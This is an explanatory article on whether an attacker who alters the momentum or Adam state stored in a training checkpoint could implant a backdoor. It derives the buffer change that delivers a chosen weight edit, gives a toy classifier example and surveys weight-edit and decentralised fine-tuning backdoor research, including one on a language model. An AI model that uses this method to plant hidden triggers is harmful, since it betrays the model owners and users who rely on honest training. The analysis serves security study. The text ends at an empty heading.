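# Implanting backdoors by manipulating optimizer momentum: the idea and its limits

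## What are momentum and a backdoor?

Momentum is a running record of past gradients that most training software keeps while adjusting a neural network. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors that come from doctored training data, and have done far less work on whether tampering with the momentum could produce one.

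### Gradient descent and momentum

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, written θ. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights and a set of examples with the right answers attached. A loss function scores each prediction, and a higher score means a worse prediction. The gradient g is a vector with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its gradient:

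θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t)

Here t is the step number, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Training sets are usually too large to go through at every step, so the software computes each step's gradient on a new batch, often one or two hundred examples drawn at random. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) explains that SGD assumes every batch is equally likely to be drawn. Under that assumption, the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, though the gradient of any single batch may be far from it.

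Momentum smooths out these differences between batches. The optimizer, the part of the software that turns gradients into changes of the weights, keeps a vector v with one number per weight. This is the momentum buffer. At each step the optimizer shrinks the buffer by a factor μ, the momentum coefficient, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights along the result:

v(t+1) = μ v(t) + g(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η v(t+1)

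A common value for μ is 0.9. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found it repeatedly when they compared the settings in 15 papers on attacks and defences. With that value, a gradient that stays the same at every step makes the buffer grow to as much as ten times the gradient's size, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the gradient flips its sign at every step, successive contributions mostly cancel, and the buffer is only about half the gradient's size.

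An example with a single weight shows a side effect of momentum. The loss is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ and the optimum is 0. The weight starts at θ = 10 with an empty buffer, η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. Plain gradient descent takes it to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Momentum takes it to 9, 7.2 and 4.86, which is much faster, and after the fifth step it is at −0.29, almost at the optimum. The gradient there is close to zero, but the next step takes the weight to −2.57 because the buffer still holds a large value from earlier steps. Old contents of the buffer can thus move a weight where the current gradient would not.

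The two momentum equations above follow *SGD*, the optimizer's documentation page in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Other authors write momentum differently, which matters when reading or comparing stored buffers. Shumailov and colleagues multiply each gradient by the learning rate η before adding it to the buffer. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Learning rate applied twice for momentum when using SGD* explains that the two forms are equivalent as long as the learning rate stays constant. When it changes, PyTorch's form rescales the whole step at once, whereas in the other form the gradients already in the buffer keep the scale of the old learning rate.

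Some papers also multiply the incoming gradient by (1 − μ):

v(t+1) = μ v(t) + (1 − μ) g(t)

Scaling each new gradient by 1 − μ makes the buffer a weighted average of past gradients, ten times smaller at μ = 0.9. A learning rate ten times larger gives the same path for the weights, so the choice of form doesn't matter for ordinary training. In the unscaled form, a stored value of 1 and a new gradient of 1 contribute to the next update in the ratio 0.9 to 1. In the scaled form, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1. The effect of an attacker adding 1 to the buffer therefore depends on which form is in use. PyTorch offers the scaling through a setting named dampening, which is zero by default.

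### Adam, and what a checkpoint holds

Many training runs use Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares, plus a counter of the steps taken. Kingma and Ba use the letter v for the average of squares. Since v already stands for the momentum buffer here, the average of squares is s below, and m is the average of gradients:

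m(t+1) = β₁ m(t) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

s(t+1) = β₂ s(t) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

m̂ = m(t+1) / (1 − β₁ⁿ) and ŝ = s(t+1) / (1 − β₂ⁿ), where n = t + 1 is the step counter

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

All operations apply to each weight separately. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. PyTorch's *Adam* uses the same formulas and defaults. The average m is a momentum buffer in the scaled form. Dividing by √ŝ gives each weight its own step size, so consistently large gradients do not lead to consistently large steps.

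Adam uses the counter to correct both averages, which start at zero and are too small at first. After one step, m is only 0.1 g and s only 0.001 g². Dividing by 1 − 0.9 and 1 − 0.999 restores g and g², so the first step has size η. Without the correction, it would be about three times as large. Kingma and Ba show that Adam's steps normally stay within roughly η per weight, however large the gradients. They take for granted that both averages come from the same gradients.

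SGD with momentum is still used alongside Adam, so an account of tampered momentum has to cover both. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) attributes Adam's popularity to default settings that work across many kinds of problem, while *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends SGD with momentum as the baseline when the goal is the best possible test performance.

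Long training runs may stop because a machine fails or because someone wants to continue later, so the software saves checkpoints. These usually hold both the weights and the optimizer state, which is the momentum buffer or, for Adam, the two averages and the counter. Restoring only the weights would resume training without the optimizer's record of past gradients. Restoring Adam's averages but restarting the counter at zero would make the first step about a third of its proper size, while restoring the counter without the averages would make it about three times too large.

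In the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models*, Inkawhich (2018) therefore tells users to save the optimizer's state along with the weights if they plan to resume training, and notes that such a checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model alone. That range is consistent with momentum storing one extra number per weight and Adam storing two. A model needs only its weights to answer queries, so a tampered optimizer state can do harm only if someone resumes training from it.

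PyTorch keeps the optimizer's saved state in a separate object from the weights, with an entry labelled "momentum_buffer" for each block of weights. When it loads this state, PyTorch matches the entries to the model's weights by their position in a list, "WITHOUT additional verification", according to the documentation. That phrase refers only to the matching, but the documentation also describes no check that honest training could have produced the loaded values.

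### Backdoors and how to measure them

An attacker can manipulate the training of a road-sign classifier so that it labels any picture with a small yellow patch in the corner as "stop sign", whatever the picture actually shows. Without the patch, the classifier works as its owner expects. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same example. In the classic experiment, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a backdoored detector mistook stop signs with a sticker for speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time.

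The trigger doesn't have to be a patch. Lachnit and Karame distinguish artificial triggers, which someone adds to the input, from semantic triggers, which are natural features of the input, such as a car being green. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for language models, the meaningless word "cf" at the start of a film review.

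Two numbers describe a backdoor. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and T(x) for the same input with the trigger added. Then, for the patch example:

clean accuracy = the share of ordinary test images for which f(x) is the right label

attack success rate = the share of test images for which f(T(x)) is "stop sign"

If a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If it labels 950 of them "stop sign" after the patch is added to all 1,000, the attack success rate is 95%. When 100 of the images really are stop signs, even a model without a backdoor will score about 10% on the second measure, so a fair test either leaves those images out or also reports that model's score. Lachnit and Karame call the two measures "main task accuracy" and "backdoor accuracy", and Shumailov and colleagues call the second "trigger accuracy".

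An attacker wants both numbers high. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on test images the customer has kept back. Those images contain no triggers, so the check does not activate the backdoor. With a yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored model's average clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor.

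Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first whenever the second detects the trigger. The attacker normally cannot add a second network, because the customer fixes the design, so the attacker has to find weights that make the single network do both jobs. An attack on momentum therefore succeeds only if tampering with the buffer leads the weights to such values.

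### What an attacker might control

Some kinds of training, such as federated learning, let outsiders take part by design. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. Lachnit and Karame mention Google's Gboard keyboard and the personalization of Apple's Siri as examples. In each round, a central server sends the current weights to some of the clients. Each client trains on its own data for a while and returns the change in its weights. The server then combines the changes, usually as an average in which clients with more data count for more. A client that an attacker has taken over can use any data, train in any way, and send back any numbers. Researchers call such a participant a Byzantine worker, both in federated learning and in other distributed training.

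Other attackers have less access than this, or more. From least to most:

1. Examples. The attacker adds or alters some training examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a stricter version the attacker cannot change the labels.
2. The order of the examples. Every example is genuine, but the attacker decides which ones arrive together and when. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk or the storage software.
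3. One worker in distributed training, who sends updates to the server but has no say over the other workers.
4. The saved optimizer state. The attacker rewrites the momentum buffer, or Adam's averages and counter, between two stretches of training. If the weights, data and code stay as they were, this is a state-only attack.
5. The training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) the attack code runs inside training and balances the backdoor task against the model's proper task as it goes.
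6. The weights. The attacker edits the finished model or swaps it for another. Abbasi and colleagues include here attacks that flip single bits in a computer's memory.

The ranking is rough because a checkpoint often keeps the weights and the optimizer state in one file, and a person who can rewrite one can usually rewrite the other. Such a person would have little reason to alter the momentum buffer, since changing the weights is more direct. An attack on the optimizer state alone makes practical sense mainly when the weights are protected and the rest of the checkpoint isn't, for instance when an engineer compares the weights with a trusted copy but loads the optimizer state unchecked.

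Perhaps for this reason the fourth item is missing from the standard lists. NIST names six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, limits on control over labels, and the ability to send queries. The nearest is control of the model, but NIST defines this in terms of the model's parameters (weights), which do not include the optimizer state.

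Suppose someone adds a vector d to the momentum buffer in a checkpoint and changes nothing else. The weights are still clean, so searching them would find no backdoor. The owner then resumes training with untampered data and code. The first update moves the weights by an extra −ημd, and later updates add progressively smaller shifts. Could these shifts create a backdoor?

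## How long does a change to the momentum last?

At the usual settings, a change to the momentum buffer fades within a few dozen steps. In that time it shifts the weights, and that shift may fade, last or grow, depending on how it changes later gradients.

### The push from one change

Suppose two copies of a checkpoint are identical except that one has a vector δ (the d of the previous section) added to its momentum buffer. Both train on the same batches, and we assume for now that their gradients are the same. At each step the optimizer multiplies both buffers by μ and adds the same gradient to each, so the buffers differ by μδ after one step and by μᵏδ after k steps.

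Each step also moves the weights by −η times the buffer. Adding up the steps gives the gap between the tampered weights and the clean ones:

−η (μ + μ² + … + μᵏ) δ = −η · μ(1 − μᵏ)/(1 − μ) · δ

As k grows, μᵏ goes to zero and the total push approaches −ημ/(1 − μ) times δ. For μ = 0.9 this is −9ηδ. The change to the buffer halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 steps, so half of the total push is applied in that time and 90% within 22 steps. After 100 steps about 0.003% of δ is left in the buffer. For μ = 0.99 the change halves every 69 steps, the total push is −99ηδ, and 37% of δ is left after 100 steps.

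*How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025) writes the momentum buffer as a sum of all past gradients, with older ones counting exponentially less. Once the terms that shrink exponentially with the number of steps become negligible, gradient descent with momentum behaves almost like plain gradient descent with a different step size and a mild penalty on large gradients. The contents of a tampered starting buffer would be another of these shrinking terms, so they would fade from later updates, but they would already have moved the weights.

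### When the gradients respond

The assumption of equal gradients fails as soon as the weights differ, because a network with shifted weights makes different errors. We can work out what happens using a loss with a single weight, hθ²/2, whose gradient is hθ. Here h is the curvature, or how steeply the sides of the valley rise. The example in the previous section had h = 1.

The update rule θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηv(t+1) gives the buffer in terms of two successive weights. Substituting this into the rule for the buffer removes v altogether:

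θ(t+1) = (1 + μ − ηh) θ(t) − μ θ(t−1)

The rule is linear, so the gap between the tampered weight and the clean one follows it too. A gap that changes by the same factor λ at every step satisfies the rule if

λ² − (1 + μ − ηh) λ + μ = 0

Each of this polynomial's two roots contributes a part of the gap. That part fades if the root's magnitude is below 1 and stays if the root is exactly 1. Three curvatures, all with η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, show the range of outcomes.

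When h = 0, the loss is flat and the polynomial factors into (λ − 1)(λ − 0.9). The root 0.9 describes the fading buffer. The root 1 describes the weight, which ends up shifted by −0.9δ from where it would have been and never returns, because no gradient pulls it back.

With h = 0.001, the roots are about 0.9990 and 0.9009. The weight moves almost as far as on the flat loss, reaching −0.87δ around step 45. It then drifts back, and its remaining displacement halves about every 690 steps.

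With h = 1 the roots are 0.9 ± 0.3i, which are complex with size √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so the gap swings between negative and positive as it shrinks. It is largest at the fourth step, at −0.23δ, and has changed sign by the tenth. The swings halve in size about every 13 steps.

| Curvature h | Largest gap | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 1,000 steps | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 δ | 0.90 δ | 0.90 δ | none, the gap is permanent |
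| 0.001 | 0.87 δ | 0.83 δ | 0.33 δ | about 690 steps |
| 1 | 0.23 δ | under 0.002 δ | practically 0 | about 13 steps |

A steeper valley doesn't shorten the half-life of 13 steps, because the two roots always multiply to μ and so the larger one can't be smaller than √μ. With these settings, the half-life is the same for every curvature from about 0.026 up to 38, where training becomes unstable. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives the same behaviour for linear regression. In oscillating directions, the error shrinks by a factor of √μ per step whatever the curvature or learning rate, while in nearly flat directions it shrinks as slowly as under plain gradient descent.

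Close to a minimum, a network's loss is roughly quadratic, so the weight space splits into directions that each have their own curvature. Each direction behaves like the one-weight example. The part of δ along curved directions has no effect after perhaps a hundred steps, while the part along flat directions leaves a lasting shift in the weights.

Large networks may have plenty of flat directions. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, report the conjecture that the minima of such networks form large connected regions of low loss. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would close a gap even in a flat direction, but slowly. With a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the gap would take about 69,000 steps to halve.

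The curvature can also be negative, as at the top of a hill. With h = −0.001, the larger root is about 1.001 and the gap doubles about every 700 steps. With h = −1, it doubles about every two and a half steps. The formula stops being accurate once the gap is large enough for the curvature to change, so we can't use it to predict where the growth ends.

### Adam's two averages

Adam's average of gradients, m, fades as the momentum buffer does, with a half-life of 6.6 steps at the default β₁ = 0.9. A change δ to m moves each weight by roughly −9ηδ/√s in total, where η is the learning rate and s is Adam's average of squared gradients. The effect therefore depends on the size of δ relative to √s. Tampering can push a weight past Adam's usual limit of about η per step. For example, an m ten times as large as √s would move the weight by about 9η in the first step.

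A change to the average of squares, s, lasts far longer. With β₂ = 0.999, its half-life is about 690 steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise estimates that s takes on the order of 1,000 steps to settle at the start of training. The difference matters to anyone who watches a run only briefly after restarting it. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) followed a disturbance for eight steps and noted that this covers much of m's decay but very little of s's. At the default settings, 43% of a change to m and 99% of a change to s remain after eight steps.

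A change to s alters the size of a weight's update but not its direction. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) derives this by differentiating the update rule of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Raising m always pushes the weight down. Raising s shortens the step that m would have produced, so the sign of its effect depends on the sign of m, and it has no effect if m is zero.

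If gradients keep a steady size, raising s also has a longer-lasting effect than lowering it. Multiplying s by 100 shrinks updates to a tenth of their normal size, and they take about 3,500 steps to get back to half. Dividing s by 100 makes the first update about nine and a half times too large, but new squared gradients quickly raise the average, and after about 280 steps updates are only twice their normal size.

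Mild versions of the second case occur in ordinary training. *COPUS* (2026), a system that changes the batch size during training, raises the learning rate whenever it enlarges the batch, while s still reflects the earlier gradients. The updates are then too large for a few steps, and the loss spikes. All the spikes in its experiments were brief and went away without intervention.

Some optimizers have a memory that does not decay. AdaGrad, which *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) lists among the adaptive methods that preceded Adam, divides by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far. Later gradients only add to this sum, so they dilute any tampering but never remove it. If someone multiplies the sum by 100 after n steps of steady gradients, the step size takes another 32n steps to recover to half of what it would have been without the change.

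AMSGrad, available as an option in PyTorch's Adam, divides by the largest value that s has ever reached. A raised maximum stays until honest training exceeds it, which may never happen. A lowered maximum lasts one step at most, because the next update sets it to at least the current s. In both optimizers, the permanent memory can slow updates to chosen weights, but it can't keep pushing those weights in a particular direction.

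### Small changes in real training runs

In *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how small errors in Adam's two stored averages affect the next step. They wanted to shrink checkpoints by storing these averages less precisely.

The difficulty is that the optimizer divides by √s, so where s is tiny, a tiny error in it can change the update a lot. On a million weights from OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, a standard 8-bit format changed the next update by more than 1% of a learning rate for 2,469 weights, and by 12.9% in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a compressed value only if it provably keeps the next update within 1% of a learning rate, and store the rest exactly.

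They then resumed training from 96 checkpoints compressed under this rule and 24 with the state stored in full. After 100 more steps, the average loss of the language models differed from that of the uncompressed runs by less than 0.0002. The differences were larger for ResNet-18, an image classifier, at up to 0.009 on average for the most thoroughly searched format.

However, models with a similar loss can still differ. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only the weights, only m or only s in a saved checkpoint, by nominal amounts between one part in a million and one in ten thousand. They then continued training the changed copy and an unchanged one on identical batches. In the main model, which had 76.8 million weights, how far the two copies' updates drifted apart depended mostly on when the change was made. Two hundred steps after a change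 of one in 100,000, the updates differed by about half their own size, averaged over the checkpoints, whether the change was to the weights (0.505), m (0.507) or s (0.529).

By then less than a billionth of a change to m is left in m itself. The difference survived because it had entered the weights. The altered weights produced different gradients, which changed the weights further, and in some stretches of training this feedback made the difference grow, much like in the one-weight example with negative curvature.

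The size of the effect depended on the checkpoint. After 1,000 further steps from the checkpoint at step 2,000, the changed copies' weights differed from the original's by about 40% of the weights' size, and the copies disagreed with the original on the most likely next word piece in about 27% of cases. From the checkpoint at step 4,000, the weights stayed within 1.5% of the original's, and the copies disagreed with it in 1% to 1.5% of cases. The loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 from either checkpoint.

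The same contrast between checkpoints appeared with other random starts, though at different steps. In a larger model with 1.5 billion weights, the disagreement was only about 2.3% after both 200 and 1,000 steps. Changing the order of the batches, which can vary in any training run, caused more divergence than any of these edits to the state.

So a change to m can affect a run long after the change has decayed from m, and the effect can be hard to detect in the loss. But an attacker needs to steer the run to a particular outcome, not just change where it ends up. Liu and colleagues did not aim their changes at any outcome, so their results don't show whether a change to m can implant a backdoor.

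In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi (2026) came closer to a controlled test of what m and s each do by exchanging one or the other between training runs while keeping the weights fixed. The networks were tiny and compressed two signals into two numbers. Two kinds of training history produced networks that favoured the same signal to nearly the same degree. Takahashi then trained all of them for ten steps in a way that favoured the other signal, and the networks with one history shifted much further than those with the other.

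Exchanging m between the groups barely changed this difference. Exchanging s reversed it, from 0.197 to −0.127 on an index of which signal the network reconstructs better. Exchanging s in the first layer alone, which held only 5.9% of its total, reduced a difference of 0.191 to 0.012. The pattern of s across the weights can therefore determine which parts of a network learn fastest, even though s doesn't set the direction of any weight's update. After 500 steps, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

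The small effect of m in this experiment is weak evidence about tampering, because both values of m came from honest training and so had an ordinary size. An attacker could write in a much larger value.

### When hardware corrupts the gradients

Faulty processors sometimes compute wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites Google's report of such disruptions every week or two while training its Gemini models. A wrong gradient enters Adam's averages, so it accidentally changes the momentum, but it also directly changes the current step.

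Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately caused such faults by flipping chosen bits in a graphics processor's matrix multiplications. They did this while training language models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights with AdamW on a single processor. Only flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, measurably worsened the loss. Nearly all of the lasting increases in loss, including the loss bumps, came from faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, mostly left the loss unharmed.

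After a one-step fault at step 500, the loss at step 1,000 was 4.30, the same as without a fault. After a nine-step fault, it was 4.35. In each case the size of the weight updates jumped immediately, then the loss gradually rose before falling and settling slightly above its earlier level. Longer faults led to higher peaks in the loss and slower recovery.

The damage from repeated faults added up. With a fault about every 100 steps, the smallest model reached a loss of 3.61 after 10,000 steps, compared with 3.50 without faults. Altenbernd and colleagues estimate that each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. When they recomputed every suspicious step, the loss returned to 3.50.

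In the experiments that compared individual faults, the weights differed from those of the fault-free run in every case, even where the loss recovered to match. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults, reports the same pattern and calls it "gradual drift". Both results fit the one-weight example, in which a shift along a flat direction persists without affecting the loss, but small differences between runs could also have grown, as they did for Liu and colleagues.

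Two of the failures involved the optimizer state. Training runs usually clip gradients, which means scaling them down when their overall size exceeds a limit. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made s infinite. An infinite number stays infinite when multiplied by 0.999, so s never decayed, Adam kept dividing by infinity and training stopped for good. With clipping, an infinite gradient was scaled to zero, and the optimizer moved the weights using only what m already held. These momentum-only steps are the closest that ordinary accidents come to the pure push worked out above, and Altenbernd and colleagues leave open how dangerous they are.

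Averaging squared gradients over more steps may make corruption more harmful. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained language models on 12 machines with real faults and compared the results with those from a healthy machine. With β₂ = 0.95, no faulty machine's final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy machine's. With β₂ = 0.999, which averages over more steps, six machines exceeded that margin, and the worst was 3.1% higher.

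This is weak evidence about memory itself, because training with the higher setting was less stable even on the healthy machine. The stage of training also mattered. At a high learning rate, one faulty machine's run collapsed when it started from scratch, but runs that continued from a healthy checkpoint taken after warm-up finished within 0.05% of the healthy run.

### When a restart loses the state

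Deleting the momentum buffer is equivalent to adding δ = −v. If the gradient has been steady, the weights lose nine steps' worth of movement at μ = 0.9, and training then continues. Resetting Adam is more disruptive. With both averages and the step counter at zero, its first step has the full size η, as at the start of training. In a settled run, most weights move much less per step because their gradients partly cancel from batch to batch.

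Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, measured how pauses affect training on hardware that has to pause often, such as satellites that lose solar power in the earth's shadow. Mitra fine-tuned a small GPT-2-style language model for 1,500 steps with AdamW. When the software restored the full optimizer state after every pause, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 24.86, the same as without pauses.

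Discarding both averages at each pause, then raising the learning rate gradually, gave 25.61 with frequent short pauses and 25.21 with long ones. For an image classifier trained with ordinary momentum, discarding the buffer at each of many short pauses lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 85.5%, about as much as the random variation between runs. Both results come from discarding optimizer state repeatedly, so discarding it once should do less harm.

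*LLMTailor* (2026), a tool for saving checkpoints, warns that leaving out Adam's averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

Changes to the saved weights can also do harm that appears only later. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) enlarged some weight matrices in a 124-million-weight model and shrank their partners so that the model's outputs stayed the same. The loss hardly changed at the restart, but perplexity was 3.78 higher by the end of training.

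Losing the state can even help when the task has changed and the old gradients no longer apply. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) cleared Adam's averages at intervals while training game-playing agents, whose learning targets keep moving. Clearing m alone did little, clearing s alone improved results considerably, and clearing both worked best.

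## Could a change to the saved optimizer state implant a backdoor?

In principle, a change to the saved optimizer state could implant a backdoor. With ordinary momentum, adding a vector to the buffer has nearly the same effect after a few dozen steps as editing the weights directly, and researchers have repeatedly created backdoors with small weight edits. But no published experiment appears to have produced a backdoor by changing only a stored optimizer state. The argument for this attack is therefore theoretical, and several of its steps hold only under certain conditions.

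### A delayed edit of the weights

The attacker wants the weights to end up at θ + Δ instead of θ, where Δ is an edit that adds the backdoor. The momentum buffer has one entry for every weight, so it is large enough to hold Δ.

As the previous section derived, a change δ to the buffer moves the weights by −ημ/(1 − μ) · δ in total, provided the gradients stay the same. Setting this equal to Δ gives the buffer change that an edit requires:

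δ = −(1 − μ)/(ημ) · Δ

Every edit Δ has a matching δ. Combining the weights and the buffer into one quantity makes the match clearer:

z = θ − ημ/(1 − μ) · v

This is the point where the weights would come to rest if all later gradients were zero. Inserting the two momentum equations gives

z(t+1) = z(t) − η/(1 − μ) · g(t)

So z follows plain gradient descent with a learning rate ten times as large (at μ = 0.9), except that the gradient comes from θ and not from z. Editing the weights by Δ moves z by Δ, and so does the matching change to the buffer. With a weight edit, θ jumps at once. With a buffer change, θ takes a while to catch up with z:

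| Steps after the restart | Share of the edit now in the weights | Share of the change left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 52% | 48% |
| 22 | 90% | 10% |
| 44 | 99% | 1% |

A very simple classifier is enough to show the whole attack. It multiplies each pixel of a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. Suppose one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training picture. The gradient for that pixel's weight is the classifier's error times the pixel's value, so it is always 0 and training never changes the weight. If the weight started at 0, it is still 0, and so is its entry in the momentum buffer.

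Suppose someone sets that buffer entry to −5, with η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. Over the next few dozen steps the weight climbs to 4.5, and it stays there because no gradient pulls it back. Ordinary pictures get the same scores as before. In the usual logistic model, a picture with a score of −3 has a 5% probability of being a stop sign. Turning its corner pixel white raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to 82%.

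The attack is harder on a deep network because the weights interact and most of them also contribute to ordinary answers. It requires an edit that adds the backdoor, leaves other answers unchanged, and is small enough for the momentum buffer to produce.

### Backdoors from direct edits of the weights

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) asked how far a trained model's weights have to move to implant a backdoor. They trained each model further to keep its original answers on ordinary examples and to give the attacker's label on copies that carried a trigger. After each step, they forced every weight back to within ε of its original value.

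The image classification experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel black square in the lower right corner, and the target label was "dog". The test images included dogs, so an untouched model would score about 10% on attack success.

| Network and clean accuracy before the edit | Largest change per weight (ε) | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
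|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 91.48% | 0.002 | 86.82% | 18.11% |
| | 0.005 | 87.27% | 90.62% |
| | 0.01 | 89.76% | 99.78% |
| ResNet-56, 93.27% | 0.002 | 89.34% | 75.39% |
| | 0.005 | 91.95% | 99.92% |
| | 0.01 | 92.23% | 99.99% |

At ε = 0.005, the edit to ResNet-20 was 4.2% as long as the weight vector. The deeper network needed smaller changes per weight. Results were similar for two kinds of text classifier, where the trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence. With ε = 0.01, the attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on three datasets, compared with about 50% for guessing. The tightest limits reduced clean accuracy, probably because the model can't fit the backdoor with such small weight changes without getting some ordinary inputs wrong.

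Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, suggest why such small edits exist. The clean and backdoored models have the same task on ordinary inputs and differ only on triggered ones, so weights that handle both should lie near the clean weights. For a simple linear classifier, they argue that the distance is small when the trigger is strong and sits on features that hardly vary in ordinary data, such as a blank corner of an image. The toy classifier above is the extreme case. In their experiments, models that started from clean weights nearly always reached a backdoored solution nearby.

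Garg and colleagues still found their edits by training on poisoned data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, implanted backdoors without training. They looked for neurons that contribute little to ordinary answers, strengthened their response to the trigger, and connected them to the output for the attacker's label. They needed 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the training data. On four image datasets and four network designs, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

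In later work, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) changed only one bit of one weight. Their attack had an average success rate of 99.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.06% on average. The results cover several network designs and four datasets, including ImageNet, a large image collection. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which heavy use of one row of a memory chip flips bits in a neighbouring row.

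Each of these edits took effect all at once in a model that was ready for use, whereas an edit delivered through the buffer would arrive in portions during training. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues tested something close to this in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026). Several parties jointly fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, on questions about finance, and each party held a quarter of the layers. The attacker computed a weight edit for its own quarter in advance from the public starting model, then added 10% of that edit every 25 steps during fine-tuning until the whole edit was in.

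Afterwards the model answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger word, compared with 20% after fine-tuning without the attack. The loss on held-out finance data barely changed. So an edit prepared for the starting weights still worked after those weights had been trained on unrelated data.

The resemblance to momentum is imperfect because momentum would apply the edit faster. At μ = 0.9, the buffer applies 10% of the edit in the first step, 9% in the second and 8.1% in the third, so most of it arrives within 22 steps rather than 250. Ersoy and colleagues also tried adding the entire edit at the start, and momentum is closer in speed to that version. Later safety training erased that backdoor, whereas the gradual version still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts.

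### How large the buffer change has to be

The factor (1 − μ)/(ημ) is inversely proportional to the learning rate η. With μ = 0.9, the change to the buffer must be about 1.1 times as large as the intended edit when η = 0.1, and 111 times as large when η = 0.001. Raising μ to 0.99 lowers the factor at η = 0.001 to about 10, because the buffer then keeps changing the weights for more steps. In the form of momentum that multiplies gradients by η before storing them, the factor at μ = 0.9 is 0.11 at any learning rate, but an unmodified buffer is also smaller by a factor of η, so the attacker gains nothing.

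Whether such a change is large depends on the size of an honest buffer. For language models, Altenbernd and colleagues describe clipping gradients to an overall length of 1 as common practice. With that limit and μ = 0.9, an honest buffer can never be longer than 10. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so an edit that moves each of them by at most 0.005 has a length of at most 2.6. Producing this edit takes a buffer change of up to 2.9 when η = 0.1, which is below the maximum of 10, but up to 289 when η = 0.001, which is far more than honest training could produce. Clipping would not stop the change, because it acts on gradients before they enter the buffer.

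Training schedules usually start with a high learning rate and lower it later. Early on, the attacker needs to make only a modest change to the buffer, but the weights still have most of their training ahead and may move far from the state the edit was designed for. Near the end, the weights are almost final, but the change has to be enormous.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* derives exact formulas for the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen change in the network's output. Multiplying that minimum by (1 − μ)/(ημ) would give the smallest change to the momentum buffer that an attacker would need, as long as the gradients do not change in response.

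### What the attacker has to know

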